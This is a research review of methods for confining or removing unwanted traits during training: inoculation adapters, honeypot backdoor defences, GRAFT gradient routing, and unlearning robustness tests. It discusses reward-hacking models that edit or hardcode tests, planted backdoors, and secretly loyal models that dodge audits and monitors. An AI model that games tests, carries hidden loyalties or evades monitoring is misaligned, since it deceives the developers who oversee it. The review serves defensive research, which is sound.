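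The earlier attempt at gradient routing without labels needed the same kind of direction to sort individual solutions, which is harder. The best direction computed without labels scored 0.45 on a scale where perfect sorting scores 1, and even a direction fitted to the correct labels reached only 0.69. Preventative steering only needs the vector to make the trait more likely overall, so a direction that is useless for sorting solutions might still work for steering.

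Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the opposite of preventative steering. It removes the directions associated with the unwanted trait from the model's activity during training, so the model has to fit the examples without those directions. Riché and colleagues compared the two methods on nine pairs of wanted and unwanted traits. On average, preventative steering gave the better balance between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one.

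### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can supply traits that an instruction can't produce. Ward and colleagues trace this idea to a 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues on making harmful behaviour unlearnable. In the version that Riché and colleagues published in June 2026, the developer follows three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They can come from an unrelated kind of text.
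2. Attach this inoculation adapter and freeze it. Then train a new adapter, the task adapter, on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and release the model with the task adapter.

One experiment used a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports, which causes emergent misalignment. The researchers translated the answers into French, so that answering in French was the wanted trait and misalignment the unwanted one. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned. The released model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was less misaligned than one trained with an inoculation prompt, and it answered in French about as reliably.

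Measuring both traits helps catch methods that suppress the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Setting the learning rate to zero, for example, would prevent misalignment completely, but the model would learn no French either. A method that stopped the model from applying anything it learned to new situations would have a similar drawback.

Across the nine pairs of traits, the basic inoculation adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the model lost more of the wanted one than it did with inoculation prompting or preventative steering. Riché and colleagues therefore added gates, which learn during training how strongly to apply the inoculation adapter to each token. With gates, the model kept about as much of the wanted trait as with preventative steering and showed less of the unwanted one. But the confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between pairs of traits,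 so the size of any advantage is uncertain.

Two control experiments help explain the effect. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers of the same overall size gave no more protection than ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter carrying an unrelated trait gave some protection, but significantly less than the right one. Riché and colleagues suggest that training made the traits partly conditional on the unrelated adapter, much as training can make traits conditional on a prompt. If so, part of the protection from the right adapter may have the same cause.

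Inoculation adapters have the clearest advantage over prompts for things the model can't or won't do on request. Riché and colleagues invented a cipher that moves each letter of a word forward in the alphabet, the first by 7 places, the second by 8, and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". They trained a model on French answers written entirely in this cipher, hoping that it would learn French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt didn't help because the model couldn't write in the cipher when asked. With an inoculation adapter already trained to use the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning to encode it, although it had never seen an unencoded French word during this training. The adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model whose safety training made it refuse the inoculation prompt.

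The cipher is a capability, so the method isn't limited to dispositions. The experiment also shows how much preparation the method requires, since somebody had to isolate the cipher from French and train an adapter on it alone.

Riché and colleagues then looked for surprising backdoors in three of the experiments where inoculation prompting had created them. They asked each model 48 questions, 40 times each, under several kinds of system prompt, including negations of the inoculation prompt, sentences with the same structure, sentences that shared its key words, and prompts related to the subject of the training data. Models trained with an inoculation prompt misbehaved under all four of these. The basic inoculation adapter produced no new backdoors in these tests. Adding gates produced a few weak ones, and a version that also gated the task adapter produced several clear ones, though still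 weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

A likely reason is that users can type a sentence resembling the inoculation prompt, but they can't reattach an adapter. Training may still have made the trait depend on the internal activity the adapter produced, and an unusual prompt could in principle produce similar activity. To look for such prompts, Riché and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one model audits another through open-ended conversations. They collected the 50 most harmful prompts found against each model and tried them on all the models. With these prompts, the models trained with inoculation adapters were no more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence that the backdoors are absent or much reduced.

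### Traps for planted backdoors

Researchers had already used removable modules differently, to defend against planted backdoors. A trigger is usually much easier to learn than the task around it, so a defender can add a small module that picks up easy patterns quickly, let it learn the backdoor, and discard it. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built such a module, called a honeypot, for BERT and RoBERTa, small language models then commonly used to classify text. They cite a 2022 method for image classifiers as the closest earlier work, though it needed a small set of examples known to be clean.

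In these attacks, the attacker adds a trigger to a small share of the training texts and changes their labels. For example, every film review containing the meaningless word "bb" might be labeled "positive". Tang and colleagues found that the early layers of RoBERTa contain enough information to recognize such triggers but too little to judge whether a review is positive. Their honeypot is a small classifier that uses only the output of the first layer, so it learns the trigger quickly and the real task badly.

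A loss function strengthens this tendency by multiplying the usual gradient by $\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability the honeypot gives to the labelled answer. An example with a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, while one with a probability of 0.04 keeps 20%. The honeypot therefore learns mostly from examples where it already gives the labelled answer a high probability.

The main classifier compares the two losses for each training example $x$:

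$$W(x) = \frac{L_{\text{honeypot}}(x)}{\bar{L}_{\text{main}}}$$

Here $\bar{L}_{\text{main}}$ is the main classifier's average loss over the last 100 steps. The main classifier ignores examples with $W(x)$ below 0.1. Suppose the average loss is 0.5. If the honeypot's loss on a review containing "bb" is 0.01, the ratio is 0.02, and the main classifier doesn't learn from that review. If the honeypot's loss on a normal review is 0.6, the ratio is 1.2, and the review counts in full.

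The honeypot therefore works more like a monitor than the removable part in gradient routing. It identifies suspicious examples, which the main classifier then skips, as in data filtering. Discarding the honeypot afterwards wouldn't remove a backdoor that the main classifier had learned from examples above the threshold.

The table shows how often RoBERTa assigned texts containing a trigger to the attacker's chosen class. The training set consisted of sentences from film reviews, 5% of which were poisoned.

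| Trigger | No defence | Best earlier defence tested | Honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningless word | 100% | 16% | 7% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 100% | 52% | 8% |
| Biblical style | 100% | 61% | 21% |
| A particular sentence structure | 100% | 59% | 23% |

Accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by only about one percentage point. That accuracy was about 93%, so even a classifier without a backdoor would misclassify about 7% of these sentences, and the defence therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the effect of the word and sentence triggers. It was less effective against triggers based on style and structure. Those attacks still succeeded up to 30% of the time on a dataset of offensive language.

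The defender didn't need to know the trigger, have any clean examples, or know whether the data contained poisoned examples. But the threshold had to be about right. When the trigger was a word, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 let 35% of attacks succeed, and raising it to 0.8 reduced ordinary accuracy to 67%. The defence also assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the task. Tang and colleagues tried to break this assumption by using fewer poisoned examples, giving half of them correct labels, and showing only part of the trigger during training. When they combined these changes, the attack succeeded 91% of the time without the honeypot and 25% with it.

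Another defence from the same year, *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, is closer to inoculation. *From Shortcuts to Triggers* (2023) trains a shallow "trigger-only" model together with the main one and combines their predictions as a product of experts:

$$p(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{trigger}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}$$

$\beta$ sets the influence of the trigger-only model. Suppose there are two classes, $\beta$ is 1, and the trigger-only model gives the attacker's class a probability of 95% while the main model gives it 50%. The combined probability is then 95%. With the usual loss, the pressure on the main model to favour that class is proportional to one minus the combined probability, so it is 0.05 instead of the 0.5 it would be without the trigger-only model. The main model therefore learns a tenth as much from the poisoned example. After training, the defender uses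 the main model alone.

Researchers are still developing the idea for image classifiers. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (August 2026) adds a shortcut alongside the main network, a direct path from the input image to the final classifier. The shortcut uses an attention mechanism to highlight important regions of the image, which helps it learn a trigger quickly. Training encourages the shortcut to hold the backdoor and the main network to hold everything else. The defender then removes the shortcut.

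All of these defences were designed for classifiers, where a backdoor links a trigger to a class. A trap for whatever is easiest to learn seems less suitable for a goal that requires judgement. For models that generate text, inoculation prompting may be the closest successor. Wichers and colleagues report that Tan and colleagues also used it successfully against planted backdoors.

### GRAFT against the alternatives

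Ward and colleagues compared several of these methods by fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on transcripts of other models solving programming tasks at a computer terminal. Half of the transcripts contained cheating. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the cheating transcripts, or a tenth of all the data, and treated the rest as unlabelled. This imitates a monitor that is always right when it flags something but misses 80% of the cheating.

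The researchers then gave each trained model 99 new tasks with flawed grading and told it to exploit such flaws instead of doing the work. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did the original model. A model trained without routing cheated on about 80% after one of its two adapters was deleted. The GRAFT model produced as many correct solutions as the one trained on filtered data, and the researchers found only honest attempts in its transcripts.

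Surprisingly, GRAFT did better than perfect filtering, which removes every example of cheating. Filtering seems to have left the original model's willingness to cheat on request unchanged, while GRAFT reduced it. The two-parameter network suggests one way this could happen. If the target is 1 for cheating transcripts and 0 for honest ones, with the same input for both, flagged examples raise $f$ alone and keep the sum of $f$ and $r$ above the average target of the unflagged examples. The unflagged examples therefore lower both parameters on average, and the flagged ones restore only $f$. Over time $r$ falls below zero, so the retained part counteracts cheating. Anchor training would limit this effect, which is untested in the real model.

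Ward and colleagues point out that refusing to cheat on request isn't always desirable, since a developer might have a good reason to ask a model to look for flaws in a test. They offer the result as evidence that GRAFT can change what a model tends to do.

The evidence is also thin. Each method had only one training run, and in this test each model attempted each task once. A model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of never cheating in 99 attempts. The test used the same instruction that the dataset's creators had used to obtain the cheating transcripts, although Ward and colleagues removed it from the transcripts before training. A differently worded instruction might have produced a different result. Ward and colleagues also chose the labelled examples at random, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a monitor consistently missed the subtler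 cheats.

Without the instruction to cheat, most of the methods differed little. All the models cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks except the one trained with no intervention and the one trained on data from which the researchers had removed only the labelled transcripts. The model trained without routing was among those that rarely cheated, and it solved more tasks correctly than the GRAFT model did.

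In the main Countdown experiment, GRAFT did better than inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but the comparison may have favoured GRAFT. Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for GRAFT and for steering, but for inoculation prompting they used the rate they had chosen for training without intervention.

The Countdown models were also tested on LeetCode programming problems, presented in the same two-file format. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated on 11.5% of these problems. After Countdown training, the released GRAFT model cheated on 9.9%, compared with about 25% for inoculation prompting and 43% for preventative steering. Both alternatives therefore left a tendency to cheat that carried over to a different task, although these figures are imprecise because each method had only three training runs.

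But in a version of Countdown where cheating earned a reward on only half of the problems, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT at both preventing cheating and teaching the game. The other problems came with a notice that the grader would ignore any changes to the test file. An instruction to cheat makes cheating more common during reinforcement learning, which leaves fewer honest attempts for training to reward. The problems without a loophole probably prevented that shortage by making the model practise honest solutions. For inoculation prompting, Ward and colleagues also needed the monitor only before training, to help choose the instruction.

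## Could a covert goal be kept separate from general ability?

A hidden loyalty is mainly a disposition, since a model with a hidden loyalty can have the same skills as an honest one and differ only in whom it serves. The loyalty could be confined to a removable part only if training built it separately from those skills and somebody flagged examples that teach it.

### The trade-off between capabilities and dispositions

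A developer who wants to prevent bad behaviour could try to confine either the capability it requires or the disposition to engage in it. Cloud and colleagues compare the two strategies in the appendix where they define these terms, and expect each to run into trouble at a different stage:

| Target | Confining it during training | Using the model after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hard, because skills are entangled | Easy (speculation) |
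| Disposition | Easy (speculation) | Hard, because the rest of the network faces unfamiliar situations |

They call the two difficulties fundamental. They label the two "easy" entries as speculation, and the appendix contains no experiment that tests them.

Cloud and colleagues use the digit autoencoder as their example of successfully removing a capability. No decoder could rebuild the digits 0 to 4 from the bottom half of its code, so a developer could freeze the encoder and safely train anything on top of it. But an encoder that separates digits is much easier to build than a language model that separates hacking from computer security. Cloud and colleagues concede that when two capabilities are entangled, removing one may necessarily harm the other, and they claim only that gradient routing plausibly offers a better trade-off.

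Deleting a disposition can leave the model's skills in place, but it changes which part of the network controls its answers. If the removable part determined the answer whenever a secretly favoured company was involved, the model's advice about that company might be honest but poor after deletion. As with reward hacking, more training on the same data could bring the disposition back.

Anchor training could improve the advice, but only if the tasks gave the model no opportunity to serve a principal the developer can't identify. Such tasks are harder to create than tasks on which cheating is impossible.

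### The parts of a loyalty

A loyalty that requires judgement has several components, and most of them have honest uses:

| Component | Honest use | Could the removable part hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| The aim of advancing the principal's interests | None | Probably |
| Knowledge of the principal and what they want | Answering questions about public figures | No, if pretraining has already taught it |
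| Noticing that a decision affects the principal | Spotting conflicts of interest | Perhaps the habit of looking, but not the ability |
| Judging whether anyone would notice | Security work, fiction | Mostly not |
| Planning, persuasion and programming | Most work | No |

The loyalty can't operate if an essential component is missing, so the developer may only need to remove the aim. Suppose the strength of the loyal behaviour is the product of three numbers:

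$$y = a\,q\,s$$

Here $a$ is the strength of the aim, $q$ is the ability to recognize an occasion to serve it, and $s$ is the skill to act. Pretraining has set $q$ and $s$ to 1, while $a$ is 0. Training on loyal examples then pushes $y$ towards 1, with half the squared error as the loss. At the first step, the gradient for $a$ is −1, but the gradients for $q$ and $s$ are 0 because each contains $a$ as a factor. So $a$ changes first, and $q$ and $s$ start to change only once $a$ is no longer 0. With small steps, ordinary training ends with $a$ at about 0.68 and $q$ and $s$ at about 1.21.

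Setting $a$ to zero would stop the behaviour, but the loyal examples would still have changed the other two numbers. If a developer routes the updates from those examples to $a$ alone, $a$ rises to 1 while $q$ and $s$ stay at 1, and setting $a$ to zero restores the original model exactly.

This calculation assumes that the network represents the aim as a single factor. A network might instead learn many separate habits, such as recommending the principal's company to investors and leaving a scandal out of summaries. Flagging the investment advice would then do little to confine the habit of omitting the scandal. A unified aim would be more dangerous, since it could produce actions the network was never trained to take, but it might be easier to remove.

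The first models deliberately trained to have a loyalty offer some evidence about how much a network has to learn to acquire one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. After training on about 60,000 conversations, each model showed the behaviour in about 70% of new conversations designed to elicit it. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, trained the same way, worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour.

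All of these loyalties fit into LoRA adapters, so a small set of added parameters can hold a narrow loyalty when the original model supplies the language ability and political knowledge. Removing the adapter would restore the original model. But the training taught no new skills alongside the loyalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a loyalty and a skill would stay separate if a model learned them together.

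The training also included conversations in which the model should not act on its loyalty. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them acted on its loyalty in 22% of conversations where the right circumstances were absent, and in 19% of those involving the wrong politician. With them, the rates were 1.5% and zero. The model therefore learned much of its restraint from these examples.

A monitor has no reason to flag good behaviour, so under gradient routing, examples of it would update the retained part too. That seems harmless in itself, because a model that has learned when to hold back from pursuing a covert goal, but has no such goal, simply behaves well. But the removable part would then probably not contain the whole loyalty.

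### Evidence from emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of narrow training that changes a model's general disposition. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

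Betley and colleagues then presented the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course, and training on that version mostly didn't have the broad effect. The code was almost identical, so learning to write it can't explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something about the intentions behind the code and applied it far outside programming.

If a few small components control such a broad change, a removable part might be able to hold them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for these components in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model. Each version had a LoRA adapter trained on a different kind of bad advice. The researchers proceeded in three steps:

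1. They computed the average difference in each model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers to 50 questions. This gave a direction associated with misalignment.
2. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model, and measured how far it moved the original's activity in that direction. They did this for 368 heads.
3. They took the five heads with the largest effect and replaced their outputs in the fine-tuned model with those of the original model.

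Three heads were among the top five in all three models. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers before the replacement, after it, and after replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers instead.

| Subject of the bad advice | Before | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
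| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. Swapping the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models also largely preserved the heads' effect, so they seem to function similarly in each model.

Five heads are a small part of the network, but replacing them left between a quarter and three fifths of the misalignment in place. The final test used only nine questions. The three models also started from the same original model, which makes it less surprising that training changed the same heads in each. Computing the direction requires examples of misaligned answers, which nobody would have for an undiscovered loyalty.

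The phenomenon may also be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected it. In one experiment, differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost at once. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures.

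### What else goes when the trait goes

Nadaf tested separability more directly in a 14-billion-parameter model. Before any harmful fine-tuning, he had the model process the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. He used the differences in internal activity to find a small set of directions, which he calls a persona subspace. The directions for four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than chance would predict.

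Adding these directions to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, without any training. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to draw on something the model already has. That is encouraging for gradient routing, because a removable adapter might need to do little more than activate it. But deleting the adapter would leave the underlying mechanism in the model, where later training or an unusual prompt could activate it again.

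Nadaf also removed the directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, with its score for that narrow behaviour falling from 0.902 to zero, where 1 means full adherence.

This result can't establish entanglement, though it looks like strong evidence of it, because Nadaf scored the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment on the same alignment scale. Anything that improved the model's answers generally would have reduced both. Giving reckless medical advice may also be part of the same disposition as the broad misalignment. A developer removing a covert goal would also want to lose its narrow forms, and would worry more about losing honest skills.

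Another of Nadaf's experiments found a trade-off of that kind. He prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by earlier misaligned models. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell somewhat, but its score for portraying a competent villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. An equivalent restriction on random directions left that score at 9.56. A novelist might want this ability, as might a security team that uses a model to imagine what a disloyal one would do.

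The timing of the intervention also mattered. Removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model's activity eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to separate the misaligned disposition from the ability to depict a bad character and delete only the disposition. If anything, this reduced the ability more than the disposition, although the test was too weak to rule out modest separation. These results favour intervening during training, as gradient routing does.

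The intervention had almost no effect when Nadaf removed the persona directions from the gradient of the weights instead of from the activity, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The network presumably produced the same activity by changing its weights in other ways. Masking only the few directions where developers expect a trait to appear may therefore fail to prevent it. Gradient routing differs because it stops a flagged example from changing the retained parameters in any direction.

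Different training schedules don't seem to separate the narrow lesson from the broad one either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules on one fine-tuning task and found no strong runs in which the model fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned on other subjects. But gradient routing might still succeed, because it controls which parameters learn from the examples, while a schedule only changes when they learn.

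A secret loyalty may also differ from emergent misalignment in ways that affect removal. Pretraining data includes many reckless and villainous characters, which may be why the model already has a persona that training can draw on. The data probably includes far fewer characters who secretly serve one particular executive. Training in such a loyalty might combine the model's existing concepts of loyalty and secrecy, or it might have to build more from scratch.

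### What GRAFT's removable adapter learned

Ward and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about what gradient routing puts in the removable part. They tested their Countdown models on LeetCode problems. With both adapters on, the models cheated on 39.6% of the problems, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% after the removable adapter was deleted.

The complete model also cheated in a new way, mostly by writing the expected answers to the visible test into its solution. In Countdown it had replaced the test, and had no opportunity to write in the answers. The removable adapter had therefore learned a tendency more general than one trick, and deleting the adapter removed that tendency too.

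The result was similar but weaker on HumanEval, a second set of programming problems. The starting model cheated on 1.4% of the problems, the complete model on 8.7%, and the model without the removable adapter on 1.2%. The complete model's cheating rate varied a lot across the eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points on HumanEval and 15.1 on LeetCode.

The low cheating rate on LeetCode after deletion may be partly due to anchor training, which used problems from the same website. The retained adapter had therefore already been trained to solve such problems honestly. This concern doesn't apply to HumanEval, but there was much less cheating to remove there.

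The tendency also depended heavily on the task's format. All of these problems used the two-file format the model knew from Countdown. Ward and colleagues tried five other formats. In one, the model could see the tests but not edit them, and the complete model wrote in the expected answers on 40.6% of LeetCode problems, compared with 12.3% for the starting model. In the other four, its rate of cheating stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's. There was little cheating to remove in those four formats, but deleting the removable adapter still lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

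The removable adapter thus held some useful skill and a tendency to cheat that was broader than the original trick but much narrower than a general tendency to cheat. The kind of loyalty that worries researchers would have to work across many formats. Countdown training may have been too uniform to produce such a general disposition. If so, the experiment can't show whether gradient routing would confine one.

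### Goals that nobody flags

Even if a loyalty is separable, gradient routing needs flagged examples of it. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that a monitor could sometimes supply them. They mixed conversations from the loyalty training into ordinary ones and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to rate how concerning 100 conversations from each mixture were. When one in eight conversations came from the loyalty training, the model gave seven the highest rating, and five of those were from the loyalty training. When one in 32 did, it gave three the highest rating, and one of those was from the loyalty training.

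If the samples contained the expected numbers, between a third and a half of the conversations from the loyalty training received the highest rating. That is more than the fifth that Ward and colleagues labelled when they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with GRAFT. But the samples are tiny, and this loyalty was easy to spot because the model encouraged people to commit violence. A model that made one company's shares sound slightly more attractive would give the monitor much less evidence.

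Some training data may show no sign of the trait. Lamerton and Roger cite *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper led by Alex Cloud, which found that language models can transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data that looks innocuous. They also cite work on backdoors that emerge when a model generalizes from individually harmless examples. A monitor that judges one text at a time would have nothing to flag in either case.

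A developer could respond by flagging data by its source, routing all text from a suspect model to the removable part, whatever it contains. This would cover hidden signals too, but deletion would also remove any useful skills that only this source taught. Leaving the source out of training would be simpler, but routing would let the developer run the model with and without the removable part and compare the answers, which might reveal what the source had taught. Cloud and colleagues suggest a related use, treating strong activity in the removable part as a warning that the model is using the confined capability.

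The developer could also train a decoy, though the published experiments have not tested this. The developer would write examples of loyalty to an invented principal and route them to the removable part, hoping that absorption would draw in any real loyalty in the unflagged data. One of Lamerton and Roger's results makes this somewhat plausible. The model trained without examples of restraint also acted for other politicians, mostly ones similar to the intended principal, so loyalties to different people may share some processing. But adding examples of restraint made the loyalty specific to one person, so an attacker who did the same might produce a loyalty that had little in common with the decoy.

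Ordinary safety training faces a similar difficulty. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, studied models with backdoors, which behave normally until a trigger appears. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, the backdoors could survive safety training, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, could hide them instead of removing them. If the trigger never appears during training, the bad behaviour doesn't either, so training can't correct it directly and a monitor can't route it.

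Traits that a model shows openly seem easier to change. After correcting for response length, *An Emergent Mirage* found that further training could repeatedly move models between misalignment and alignment. Nadaf's results suggest more caution about edits made after training. He edited one model's weights to remove the persona directions, but adding those directions to its activations brought the misalignment back as strongly as before. A prompt resembling an inoculation prompt also raised the model's preference for misaligned answers.

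### An experiment that would settle the question

The main gradient routing papers test the method on school subjects, languages, a gridworld and reward hacking, but not on a hidden loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained loyal models without gradient routing. A direct test would apply gradient routing while a model learns a hidden loyalty and a useful skill at the same time, so that the two could become entangled.

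For example, researchers could train a model to give business advice that requires it to analyse companies' interests and argue persuasively. In some of the training examples, the advice would also favour an invented company whenever the user seemed unlikely to check. Inventing the company would keep the experiment harmless and ensure that the original model had no opinion about the company. The model would have one retained adapter and one removable adapter, as in GRAFT.

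The researchers would train separate models with different flags:

- With every loyal example flagged, the experiment would test separability alone, because labelling would be perfect.
- With a random fifth flagged, it would test absorption under favourable conditions.
- With only the most blatant examples flagged, it would imitate a realistic monitor.
- With no flags, the loyalty should survive deletion. If it didn't, something other than routing would be removing it.

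The experiment would also need two comparison models, one trained on data without any loyal examples and one trained by updating both adapters on every example before deleting one of them. Suppose every loyal example was flagged and masked. If the gradient-routed model, after deletion, was as impartial as the model trained on clean data and gave equally good advice, that would show that this loyalty was separable from this skill. If it was impartial but gave worse advice, that would suggest that some of the skill had gone into the deleted adapter. If it still favoured the company, the favouritism must have come from the other examples.

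Repeating the experiment with different kinds of goal would show where separation begins to fail. The simplest goal would be a backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase. A harder one would be favouring the company in one kind of decision. The hardest would be a general aim of helping the company, which the model would have to pursue in ways no training example had shown. If the toy calculation is right, even the general aim should be removable when every example is flagged. If only blatant examples were flagged, the outcome would depend on whether the subtle favours relied on the same aim.

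The tests would have to be large and varied. A model that showed no favouritism in 200 conversations could still have a true rate of about 1.5%, which might be enough for a loyalty meant to act only on rare and important occasions. Researchers would also need several training runs, because the complete GRAFT models differed so much from one another. Those models' cheating nearly disappeared in four of five new formats, so researchers would first have to show that the complete model displayed the loyalty in each situation they tested. Otherwise, good behaviour after deletion would not show that the deletion had removed it.

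## How can one test whether a disposition is really gone?

A model that stops misbehaving after ablation may have lost the processing behind the misbehaviour, which researchers call removal, or it may still have most of that processing and lack only the last link to the output, which they call suppression. Ordinary tests can't tell these apart, because the model behaves well in both cases. But a suppressed behaviour can return after a little more training, an unusual prompt or a change to the model's internal activity.

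A toy network shows the difference. Suppose it stores the answers to 100 questions, and its output for question $i$ is

$$y_i = g\,k_i$$

where $k_i$ is the stored answer and $g$ is a gate that all the answers share. After training, $g$ and every $k_i$ equal 1. Setting $g$ to zero silences all 100 answers, and so does setting every $k_i$ to zero. Now retrain each network on question 1 alone, in small steps, until it answers correctly. In the network with the closed gate, $g$ rises to about 0.79, so the other 99 answers come back at 79% of their old strength although the retraining never touched them. The network that lost its stored answers learns question 1 and nothing else.

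### Relearning tests

Researchers test for removal by briefly retraining a model on the removed material and measuring how much comes back. Shilov and colleagues retrained every parameter of their Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They measured how much biology text each model needed before its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to catch up |
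|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the SGTM model needed about two thirds as much biology as an ordinary model is trained on, while the RMU model needed about a tenth. This is good evidence that SGTM did more than hide what the model knew.

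SGTM left the model slightly worse at general text, and a model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues retrained filtered models from earlier in training, when they were as weak on general text as the SGTM model. In the later stages, the SGTM model relearned at the same pace as the weakly filtered one. SGTM's small lead over weak filtering may therefore reflect general weakness, but a 5% or 6% slowdown in general training can hardly explain the sevenfold gap between SGTM and RMU.

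Roland and colleagues found a similar gap in their 800-million-parameter models. They compared GRAM with MaxEnt, a method for removing knowledge from a finished model. After fine-tuning on the dangerous subjects, the MaxEnt model recovered almost to the level of a model trained on all the data. GRAM, filtering and LoRA adapters on a filtered model all resisted relearning well. Across seven model sizes, larger models recovered less of their virology knowledge relative to an ordinary model of the same size.

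The 2024 results are more mixed. After 20 steps of retraining on two biology documents, Cloud and colleagues' 0.7-billion-parameter model still had a loss 0.182 above its original level on virology and 0.032 above it on general text. This means the probability it gave to the correct next token was typically about 17% lower than before on virology and 3% lower on general text, so retraining on two documents evidently doesn't restore all of the lost performance. But those figures compare the model with itself before deletion, so we can't tell from them how close it came to a model that had never learned virology.

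The 28-million-parameter story model allows a better comparison, and gradient routing does less well in it. Cloud and colleagues labelled every story about trees, applied each method, and retrained on 64 of those stories. Filtering resisted retraining best. Expand, Route, Ablate resisted it no better than RMU, after a correction for the general damage Expand, Route, Ablate had done to the model. Combining those two methods on the same model worked better than using either alone. SGTM's robustness therefore doesn't necessarily extend to every form of gradient routing.

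### Why deletion after training often fails

The network with 100 answers suggests how pruning can fail to remove its target, as may have happened in the 2024 work by Lo and colleagues. A pruning method that scores parameters by their contribution to the output will score the gate $g$ much higher than any single stored answer $k_i$, because every answer depends on $g$. The method then deletes the gate and leaves all the stored answers in place. Gradient routing avoids this if training on flagged examples forms the stored answers themselves in the removable part of the network.

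Fine-tuning a finished model to stop giving an answer may also do little more than block access to the knowledge behind it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers used English questions to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unlearning, then steered the activity with it to recover unlearned knowledge without any retraining. Chinese questions worked about as well for finding the direction, and the pattern held for three unlearning methods. These results are a worst case, since they assume an attacker who has chosen the best possible steering strength, but knowledge that steering can recover must still be in the model.

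Good behaviour before retraining can also be misleading when choosing between unlearning methods. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that, on three different models, the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most unlearned material to return afterwards.

One weakness of a relearning test is that its result depends on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared text on the same topic as the forgotten material with text that had similar sentence structure. In a model that had gone through 50 steps of one unlearning method, retraining on text with similar structure brought the forgotten keywords back after a few steps, while text on the same topic restored nothing even after many. A tester who used only text on the same topic would have concluded that the removal had succeeded.

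*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that edited a model so that it no longer completed a certain opening with a secret it had memorized. After fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain, the probability of the secret was still below 0.3%. Training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, depending on which weights the edit had changed. But the unedited model also took two steps to pass the same threshold, so such small counts are weak evidence on their own. Stronger evidence came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input, which still scored a perfect 1.000 on the edited model.

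Retraining can also raise a score by repairing general damage. In one case from *TRIAGE*, unlearning had reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's general accuracy to 26%, about the level of guessing on four-choice questions. Retraining raised its accuracy on the targeted knowledge by 17 percentage points, but it also raised general accuracy to 55%. Much of the apparent relearning was probably the model recovering its ability to answer questions at all. Models trained with gradient routing also need any general damage repaired before a relearning test, as Cloud and colleagues did with their virology model.

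### Calibration and control runs

Shilov and colleagues train a logit bias to adjust for words that ablation has merely made improbable. Each token gets its own constant, which they add to the model's score for that token in every context.

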